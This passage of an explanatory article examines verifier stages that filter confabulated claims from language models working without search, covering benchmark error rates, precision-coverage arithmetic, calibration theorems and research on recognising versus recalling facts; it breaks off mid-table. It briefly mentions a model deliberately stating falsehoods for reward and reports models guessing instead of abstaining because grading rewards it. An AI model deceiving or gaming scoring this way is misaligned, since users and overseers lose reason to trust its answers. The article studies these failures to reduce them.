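# Verifier stages against confabulation in language models that cannot look things up

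## Confabulation and the closed-book setting

A large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) confabulates when it lacks a fact and fluently states something false instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, as the birthday is in autumn. Each reply looks like a fact that someone has looked up, and only comparing them reveals that the model did not know the date.

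One defence against confabulation is a verifier stage, a second step that judges the claims in a draft and decides which to keep before anyone relies on them. With a search engine or database, this resembles ordinary fact-checking. Many systems have neither, so their verifiers have to work from what the model already contains. Whether that can help depends a good deal on the kind of error in the draft.

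### What counts as confabulation

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses "confabulation" only for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". Arbitrary here means that the answer changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that initializes the model's random choice among likely words. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, under identical instructions. A model that does not reliably know a fact can therefore still state it correctly by chance. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a cause to the definition, which is that the model answers without enough knowledge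 to support any answer.

A learned falsehood behaves differently. Here the training text itself contained the error, a popular myth for instance, and the model repeats it run after run. Asking again brings the same answer, so the repetition that exposed the invented birthdays exposes nothing. A fact that has gone out of date can have the same effect. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the British fact-checking organisation put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister in mid-September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. (This was a test of consumer products, not of models cut off from the web.)

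A model can make a reasoning error even when it isn't missing any facts. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, which can be worked out from the question itself, yet DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials and other models gave answers as high as 7. These answers vary just as the birthdays did, so variation alone does not prove that a fact is missing. In deliberate deception, a model states a falsehood to gain some reward, and its weights may contain the true answer. If they do, a verifier that looks for gaps in knowledge would not find one.

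Authors use "hallucination" for several of these at once, and they define it differently. For Kalai and colleagues, the word covers overconfident, plausible falsehoods, including myths the model learned in training. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, count only output that neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents it was given support. They treat stale or skewed training data and faulty reasoning as separate failures, so a learned myth would fall outside their definition. Farquhar and colleagues consider the broad category unhelpful because it combines distinct mechanisms. They concede that their detector, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, does not help where a model is systematically wrong. Their objection to the broad category seems right, and it matters more for a verifier than for most purposes because a method that catches invented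 birthdays may miss every learned myth.

### Working from the weights alone

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. What the model can state about the world without outside help is its parametric knowledge, and it sits in those numbers. They contain no list of facts that a program could consult, and no empty row where Kalai's birthday ought to be. For any question the model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, then the next. A date is the likely form of an answer to a question about a birthday, whether or not training supplied the right one. (Why models guess when they could decline has a statistical side, and also has to do with tests that give no credit for "I don't know".)

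A model works closed-book when it has only the prompt and its weights, with no search, documents or tools. This is common in practice. A model on a phone or laptop may have no connection. A company may have switched browsing off, or a hospital may not allow queries about patients to leave its network. In a high-volume service, searching for each claim can cost too much or take too long.

Even a model with access to search needs closed-book judgement. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, that a model with a poor sense of what it knows will call tools when it does not need them and fail to call them when it does. The system has to decide whether a fact is doubtful before looking it up, and it can base that decision only on its weights.

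### The parts of a two-stage system

The generator writes the draft, and the verifier judges it. A decision rule turns each judgement into an action, such as withholding any claim the verifier rates below some level of confidence. The generator and verifier can be separate models or one model with two different prompts.

Another of Kalai and colleagues' questions shows what the rule has to work with. They asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o gave a title, the year 2002 and Carnegie Mellon University. DeepSeek gave a different title, 2005 and Harvard; Llama gave yet another, 2007 and MIT. No title or year was correct. Each reply bundles several atomic claims, statements small enough to be true or false by themselves, and a verifier can treat them separately. Take GPT-4o's version:

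- It can pass the claim that Kalai wrote a dissertation at all.
- It can withhold the title, which leaves a shorter answer or, if nothing else remains, an abstention.
- It can qualify the year, by marking it as uncertain or by retreating to "the early 2000s".
- It can rewrite the year, putting another in its place, which is a new claim and may be just as false.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a system of this kind around a single model, Llama 65B, with no tools. The model drafts a response, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers them, and revises the response using the answers. In their example, ChatGPT is asked for politicians born in New York, and its draft lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, it answers Chicago and Boston, and both names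 are dropped from the final list. The model had the correct birthplaces from the start but did not use them when it drafted the list.

A generator can confabulate even when instructed to be careful. The birthday prompt contained such an instruction and still produced three wrong dates. An instruction relies on the same process that produces the error. A structural defence, such as a separate verifier stage, is a safeguard built into the sequence of steps, so it runs regardless of how confident the generator is.

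A structural defence does not always add much to an instruction to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compared such an instruction with a composite architecture that includes it, on 50 items and three older models. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the composite lowered the rate of such answers from 6% to 4%, a difference of one item. Both GPT-4o models also declined 10% of the items they could have answered, a problem that carried over to the composite. The case for a structural defence therefore rests less on average gains than on the occasions when a generator fails to follow its instructions. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* sets a sensible standard for medicine, which is to reduce risk through layers of safeguards without expecting to eliminate errors.

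### Precision, coverage and current error rates

Withholding doubtful claims makes the remaining claims more reliable but reduces their number. Precision is the share of stated answers or claims that are correct, and coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer. Neither figure means much without the other, since a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines everything else has perfect precision.

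On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a knowledge graph, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description for 38.8% of the entities in the questions. Gemma gave false descriptions for 58.7% and almost never declined, while Llama gave false ones for 30.0% and declined on about 31%. By this measure the two have the same breadth of knowledge, but Llama's precision was about 56% and Gemma's about 40%. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, which would frustrate users.

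Published error rates use at least three different denominators, which are easy to confuse. The *AA-Omniscience* test gives models difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, without context or tools, and tells them to answer only if confident. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so abstaining leaves the score unchanged. Its "hallucination rate", however, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions or all answers given.

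In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the latest edition of its benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports another closed-book result. The model was right on 60.1% of 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions, and unsure on 12.9%. The table gives the same measures for all three models, with the missing figures calculated from the published ones.

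| Model and test | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | about 69% | 22–24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | at most about 7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | about 68% | 31% |

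The last column gives ranges because Artificial Analysis counts partly correct answers separately. Fable 5.1 holds more facts than Carbon but also guesses far more often when it lacks the relevant one. Which model is better depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

The best net score has risen quickly, from 4.8 when Jackson and colleagues launched the test in 2025 to 44 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* table of September 2026. Carbon's 54 comes from a revised set without the questions that had become too easy. The lowest hallucination rate in the revised edition is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. In the September table, the lowest was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A rate that low means that a model hardly ever guesses wrongly, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer.

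Longer answers give more room for error. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations on legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, and required a citation for each factual claim outside programming. A judge model with web access then checked whether the cited source existed and supported the claim. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 60.0% of its checkable claims and GPT-5.2-thinking on 53.8%. With web search, the rates were 30.2% and 38.2%. These rates are averages over the four fields, and the programming rates count whole responses instead of claims. The measure is strict, because a true statement with a bad citation counts as a failure, and both models have since had successors. The same paper reports an error rate of around 1% without browsing for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, which tests well-documented topics.

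The confabulation rate depends heavily on how obscure the facts are, though not in a simple way. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models tended to decline to answer when the question was about an invented artwork or research paper, and to guess when it was about a real but little-known one. They suspect that a real but obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile but not reliable.

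### The puzzle

A verifier that withholds claims at random does not improve precision on average. Suppose a draft contains *c* correct and *w* wrong claims, and the verifier withholds a share *b* of the correct ones and a share *a* of the wrong ones. Precision changes from *c* / (*c* + *w*) to *c*(1 − *b*) / [*c*(1 − *b*) + *w*(1 − *a*)], which is an increase exactly when *a* is larger than *b*. To improve precision, the verifier must therefore be able to tell wrong claims from correct ones to some degree.

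Dhuliawala and colleagues' system removed a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. On questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", Llama 65B alone listed an average of 0.59 correct and 2.95 wrong names. With one of the verification procedures, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.68. That is 36% fewer correct names and 77% fewer wrong ones, and precision rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Losing over a third of the correct names is a serious drawback. The improvement in precision still needs explaining, because the same model wrote the draft, posed the verification questions and answered them, without any new facts. If Kalai's birthday is not stored in the weights when the model writes the draft, it is not there when the model checks the draft either. It is therefore unclear why the second pass should be better at spotting a false date than the first was at avoiding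 it.

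## How a second pass can help without new information

A closed-book verifier has no source outside the model, and processing a draft cannot add information about the world. Both premises are sound if read carefully, but it does not follow that a second pass cannot make the model's answers more accurate, as the objection to such verifiers claims.

### What a draft leaves out

The data-processing inequality, a standard result, states that if a step receives only a message, its output cannot carry more information about the message's subject than the message did. For example, an editor who knows nothing about Adam Kalai and sees only the words "born on 3 July" cannot tell whether the date is right, however long they look.

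A language model acting as verifier can use its weights as well as the draft. The inequality therefore limits it to the information in the two combined, and the weights contain much more than one sampled answer shows. Suppose a model gives 14 March a probability of 99% as Albert Einstein's birthday, but spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for an obscure person. The generator samples one date for each. "14 March" and "3 July" look equally certain in the draft, although the model gave the first about 360 times the probability of the second. The draft leaves out these probabilities, which a reader would need to judge which date to trust. A second pass can recover some of this information, for instance by sampling another answer and checking whether the two agree.

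Without an outside source, a second pass can show only whether the model's answer came from a firm memory or a guess. This is useful as long as firm memories are true more often than guesses. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite several earlier methods that identify false statements "purely from the LM itself", using its internal state, its probabilities or its answers to further questions.

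Extra processing can also help a model find an answer that the question already contains. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) and not as letters. Kalai and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, checked each letter and counted correctly.

The objection also conflates two meanings of "more accurate". A system can give more correct answers, or a larger share of the answers it gives can be correct. A verifier can increase that share without new information by withholding answers that are likely to be wrong.

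### The arithmetic of withholding

Let *a* now stand for the generator's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, and suppose that it answers every question. The verifier accepts a share *s* of the true answers and a share *f* of the false ones, and withholds the rest. Then

precision after filtering = *a*·*s* / (*a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*f*)

This is the earlier precision formula, rewritten in terms of what the verifier accepts, so precision rises exactly when *s* is higher than *f*.

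If *a* = 0.6, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, the generator answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 falsely. The verifier accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the false ones, so precision rises from 0.60 to 54/66, or 0.82, while coverage falls from 100 questions to 66. The verifier doesn't correct any answers, but it removes 28 false ones at the loss of six correct ones. If *s* and *f* are both 0.7 instead, the verifier accepts 42 correct answers and 28 false ones, so precision stays at 0.60 and coverage falls to 70 questions.

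The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of correct answers for each false one. Filtering multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*. In the example, they rise from 1.5 to 4.5 because the verifier is three times as likely to accept a true answer as a false one. The starting odds matter just as much, so a decent verifier cannot make a poor generator reliable. For Dhuliawala and colleagues' lists of politicians, *s*/*f* was about 2.8, close to the ratio in the example, but precision stayed well below one half because Llama 65B had started with five wrong names for every correct one.

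For stronger models, *s* and *f* can be estimated from results in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the birthday paper, which tested a simple verifier on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered each question twice, independently, then saw both answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it said "I don't know". The 4,326 questions came from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table gives the published results per 100 questions, with approximate values of *s*, *f* and precision calculated from them.

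| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | *s* | *f* | Precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.72, 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.53, 0.75 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.51, 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.55, 0.63 |

For all four models, *s* is clearly higher than *f*. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the least. It had already declined about a third of the questions without a verifier, which may have removed the guesses that are easiest to catch. Kalai and colleagues ran the models on default settings and do not report switching search off, so this may not be a closed-book result, but the verifier itself only compared two answers.

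In another condition, the models were instructed always to make their best guess, and the second pass chose the better of two answers instead of withholding. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points for every model, such as from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gains are small, but they contradict even the stricter reading of the objection, because the number of correct answers went up.

### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

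The probabilities that sampling throws away are useful only if they reflect real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, pushes it towards a form of calibration because it minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that is larger the lower the probability the model gave to the text that came next.

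Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining should leave a model calibrated. One could take every text to which the model assigns more than some cutoff probability, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and rescale so that all probabilities again add up to one. If the model had given this group too much or too little total probability, some factor would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will therefore have made it by the end of training. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was much less so. The probabilities available to a verifier built on a finished chatbot may therefore no longer be trustworthy.

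Calibration leads to confabulation. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, the calibrated forecast gives each date a probability of 1/365. That forecast accurately reflects the model's ignorance, but a date drawn from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and Vempala make the same point with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" because people write such things. A generator that writes whole sentences on the same principle will produce false reports of what people ate.

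Kalai and Vempala derive a minimum rate at which pretrained models hallucinate arbitrary facts, such as who ate what, whose truth no rule can establish from other facts. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the share of items appearing exactly once in a large sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. In training text, the share of these facts that appear exactly once therefore estimates how much of the world's arbitrary detail the model has missed. Kalai and Vempala prove that the hallucination rate is at least roughly this share, minus a term for miscalibration and some corrections that are small when the training set is large and false possibilities far outnumber true ones. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

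Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They call the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, so the theorem gives no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles are also usually mentioned in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, but models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

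The supplementary proof for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that this minimum is nearly as high as it could be by describing an idealized model whose error rate comes close to it. The model memorizes every answer in its training data and, for any other question, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. This example is also a good reply to the no-new-information objection. Suppose the training text always gives an answer. The model then assigns a probability of 1 to a birthday it has memorized and 1/365 to each date it might guess. A verifier that withheld every answer with a probability below one half would remove all the false birthdays and keep all the memorized ones, losing only the occasional lucky guess. So a model that has to confabulate at a known rate can contain all the information a verifier needs to stop the confabulations.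 Real models remember facts to varying degrees, and their memories and guesses are not so cleanly separated.

Such a verifier is consistent with the theorem, because the lower bound on hallucination applies only to the extent that a model is calibrated to its training text. The combined system answers "I don't know" far more often than that phrase appears in the text, so it is no longer calibrated. Kalai and colleagues stress for the same reason that hallucination is not inevitable in general. A program that answers only from a fixed question-and-answer database and a calculator, and declines everything else, never hallucinates.

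### Is judging easier than generating?

The main theorem in Kalai and colleagues seems to offer a more general argument for verifiers. It compares a model's errors when generating text with its errors on a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels texts from a finite set of plausible ones as valid or false. Half of the test examples are valid texts, sampled as often as they occur in real text, and half are false texts picked uniformly at random. Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into such a classifier by accepting a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts, and rejecting it otherwise.

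Let *g* be the probability that the model generates a false text and *m* the share of test examples that the classifier gets wrong. In the version without prompts (Theorem 1 in *Nature*), the result is

*g* ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration. More precisely, δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the total probability of those same texts in real language.

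The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- A false text above the cutoff is one that the classifier wrongly accepts. It adds 1/(2|E|) to *m*, because the false texts share half of the test equally. The model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to *g*.
- A valid text below the cutoff is one that the classifier wrongly rejects. In a calibrated model, the total probability below the cutoff matches that of real text. Valid texts can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to false texts, which the model will therefore sometimes generate.

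For example, if the model has never seen a person's birthday, 364 of the 365 possible dates are false, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong on half of the test, so *m* = 1/2. By the theorem, the model then generates a false date at least 363 times out of 364. The true rate is 364 out of 365.

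A lower error rate at judging than at generating does not show that a verifier will work. Kalai and colleagues write that generating valid text is "in some sense harder" than answering the yes-or-no questions, but the factor of two between the error rates can arise from guessing alone. A coin toss gets only half of a balanced yes-or-no test wrong, while a generator choosing among hundreds of dates can be wrong nearly every time. With the unseen birthday, the classifier's error rate is about half the generator's, even though it has no information about the date.

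A second example is worse for the inference. Suppose a model confuses two people and gives a probability of 90% to a false birthday and 10% to the correct one. Both are far above the cutoff, so the classifier accepts both and rejects the other 363 dates. In the Is-It-Valid test, a randomly chosen false date is the one given 90% only once in 364 times, so the classifier errs on just one example in 728, or about 0.14%. But when it checks the model's own drafts, it accepts all of them, and 90% are false. In the filtering formula, *s* and *f* are both 1, so precision stays at 10%.

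Two features of the theorem account for this. The classifier accepts whatever the model finds probable, which is also what the model tends to write. And the test uses false answers picked at random, while a real verifier mostly faces the false answers that its own model prefers. The theorem was built to explain why pretrained models make errors, and it does that well, but it does not show that a model can reject its own likely fabrications. (Errors that the generator and verifier share are a serious limit on any closed-book system.)

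The theorem also does not show that verifiers must fail, because a verifier need not apply a cutoff to the probability of the draft. It can use a different question or compare several answers, and there is evidence that models sometimes identify a fact as correct when they fail to generate it themselves. The SimpleQA results suggest that *s* is often higher than *f*, but this needs to be measured for each system and type of question.

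### What a wrong answer costs

Whether a filter is worth having depends on how much worse a false answer is than none. Kalai and colleagues propose putting this into the question itself as a confidence target *t*. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

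These are the scores for the 100-question example, in which the verifier reduced 60 correct and 40 false answers to 54 and 12.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score without verifier | Score with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −54 |

The verifier makes the system look worse under ordinary accuracy grading. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it turns a system that does harm overall into a useful one. With a penalty of 9, it still helps a great deal, but the filtered system scores below zero, so saying nothing would be better.

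The verifier withheld 34 answers, six of them correct, or about 18%. Withholding them raises the score if the target is above 18%. The verifier passed 66 answers, of which 82% are correct, and stating those raises the score if the target is below 82%. Between these two targets, the filtered system scores higher than a system that states every answer or one that states none. To outscore a system that states none at a target of 0.9, *s* would have to be more than six times *f*. A stricter verifier with *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05 would meet this condition, with 36 correct answers, two false ones and a score of 18.

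Most tests of language models use the top row of the table. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives little. Under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a wild guess might earn a point. In their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite making more than three times as many errors. GPT-5-mini's caution had made it look less knowledgeable than it was. When the prompt stated that only correct answers would count, it guessed too and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%.

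The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used as a verifier lowered the accuracy of all four models on the ordinary test, by between 3 and 13 percentage points. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers they tried. This supports their argument that grading discourages developers from using a technique that works, although they tried only one technique on one set of questions.

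A model that is told the penalty can adjust to it, but may not adjust enough. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even with the rule in the prompt, so they would have done better by declining every question. The check alone does not meet a strict target either. With a penalty of 3 applied to the filtered answers from the ordinary test, Gemini 3 Pro scores about 34 points per 100 questions, GPT-5 about zero, and Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 below zero. At a penalty of 9, all four score below zero.

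## Recognising a fact and recalling it

A closed-book verifier judges a claim that the generator has already produced. People often find judging a claim easier than producing one. Someone who cannot name the capital of Australia may recognise Canberra at once. If language models work in a similar way, a verifier could accept true claims more often than false ones, as a filter must, even where the generator fails. Researchers call the advantage of judging over producing the generation-verification gap, but they measure it in several ways, and the evidence for it on factual claims is mixed.

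### Three kinds of gap

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) divides such gaps into computational, aesthetic and factual ones. A computational gap arises when finding a solution takes more work than checking it. Solving a sudoku can require a long search, but anyone who knows the rules can easily check a finished grid, and the same is largely true of proofs and many computer programs. Everything the checker needs is in the puzzle, the rules and the proposed solution. But carefully reading the sentence "The game ended 98–91" won't reveal the true score, so a verifier must either remember something about the game or guess. Success at checking mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a model can check facts.

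Models can fail even at checks that are easy in principle. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models 288 small sudoku puzzles, had each model check its own solutions, and kept only those it judged correct. This raised the share of correct solutions from about 9% to 26% for Qwen-2-72B. It made no difference for the much smaller Qwen-2-7B, which solved about 2%.

People can appreciate poems they couldn't write. Models show something similar when they prefer a stronger model's text to their own, but there is no answer key for checking such judgements.

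West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argue that models generate text better than they understand it, but their claim is based on comparing models with people. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both beat human participants at writing acceptable responses but did worse than them at picking the right response from a list. A model can do worse than people at choosing and still choose better than it writes, so these results do not rule out that models recognise facts more reliably than they recall them. The tasks covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference, and none tested recall of obscure facts. The summary results do matter for verifiers, because GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors.

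For facts, Davidson and colleagues compare two scores. Generation accuracy is how often a model correctly answers an open question, such as "What is the capital of France?" Verification accuracy combines how often it accepts true answers and rejects false ones:

verification accuracy = (1 − α) · P(accept a true answer) + α · P(reject a false answer)

Here α is the share of false answers among those the model judges. A model that labels every answer true scores 1 − α, and one that labels every answer false scores α. Davidson and colleagues measure useful verification by subtracting the larger of these two scores from the model's score. The larger score is 0.5 when true and false answers are equally common.

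The raw gap can mislead without this correction. Of the six commercial models tested, OpenAI's small GPT 5.4 nano had the widest raw gap at low reasoning effort, 0.39, because it answered almost no open questions correctly and reached the right verdict 39% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Recognition comes first in training

Real facts make it hard to study how the gap develops, because hardly anyone knows how often a given fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They expressed each fact in ten differently worded sentences and trained eight existing models on them, a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2,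 with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training text contained only statements. After every pass through it, the researchers asked the models open questions and had them judge proposed answers. To offset any tendency to agree, they asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

In every family and at both sizes, the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, their verdicts could be well above chance while nearly all their open answers were wrong. This gap generally closed with further training, although it persisted in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

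The false statements in this experiment were fairly easy to reject. They paired an invented drug with a real disease, such as malaria, because there is no clear answer to whether Hoibalbali cures a second invented disease. A model could reject "Hoibalbali cures malaria" because it has learned other treatments for malaria, or just because the two names never appeared together in its training data. The results show that models learn to recognise a familiar pairing early, but not that they could reject a drug they confuse with Hoibalbali.

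In the next phase, Davidson and colleagues trained the same models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. Accuracy on open questions about the invented facts collapsed. Verification accuracy declined more gradually and levelled off at a much higher level, especially in larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts. If ordinary training works the same way, a model may still recognise many facts that it can no longer state, and a verifier could use them.

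In the last phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and continued training. The models then gave the new answer to open questions and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge them. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the models never saw a sentence denying the old fact. News reports often omit such denials too, because a reporter writing about a new prime minister has little reason to add that the previous one no longer holds the office.

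A verifier in this state would pass both "Keir Starmer is prime minister" and "Andy Burnham is prime minister". The model's own drafts should seldom contain the outdated claim, since generation follows the update. The verifier's weakness matters more when the outdated claim comes from a user's prompt or another model's draft.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same problem in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They asked whether a given song held a given rank in a given week. The false candidates were either random songs from the top ten or songs that had held that rank up to five weeks earlier or later. The odds that GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash would correctly reject a false claim were roughly 40% lower for songs from neighbouring weeks than for random songs, and the effect was strongest one week away. This is weaker evidence that outdated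 facts linger. GPT 5.4 made more errors with songs from earlier weeks than from later ones, but Gemini 3 Flash made about equally many with both. Next week's chart cannot be an outdated version of this week's, so Gemini may just have mixed up the dates.

### Where a verifier has most to offer

The experiments suggest that a model needs less exposure to a fact to recognise it than to recall it. If it has seen the fact too little, it can do neither, and a verifier can only guess. With more exposure, the model can recognise the fact but not reliably state it. With more still, it does both well, and the verifier has few errors left to catch. A closed-book verifier is therefore most useful for facts with a moderate amount of exposure.

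To test this on real facts, Davidson and colleagues asked six Google and OpenAI models about closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. They expected share prices to have the most written about them and lottery numbers the least, with more written about recent years than early ones. The results mostly followed the predicted order. The models could do neither task or could only verify on older events, and could do both on recent ones. The change came earliest for share prices, while lottery numbers never fully reached convergence. Topic and date only approximate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, which nobody outside the companies can count.

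Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning about lottery numbers shows how a model can give a verdict on a claim without knowing whether it is true. In one case, it argued that statements in such prompts often match the records they come from, and accepted the numbers. In another, it argued that such specific numbers were probably made up to test for hallucination. Neither argument concerned the draw itself. None of the six models declined to give a verdict, though several often declined to answer the corresponding open question.

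The middle range may be large for strong models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, and as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which asked for it in reverse. For instance, a model might be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. The reverse questions were harder than the direct ones when they were open-ended, but no harder as multiple choice.

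These figures probably overstate what a verifier can recover. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four, which widens the gap between the two. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which is probably among the sources that models learn best. And a multiple-choice question includes the right answer, while a wrong draft does not, so a model that can pick Oasis from a list of four bands may not reject Blur when Blur is the only name it sees.

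### A disputed basketball score

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the middle range with a dispute. Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. On games from this period, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time when asked directly. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If the model judges both proposals, the possible outcomes are:

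| Scores accepted | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's only | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Bob's only | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
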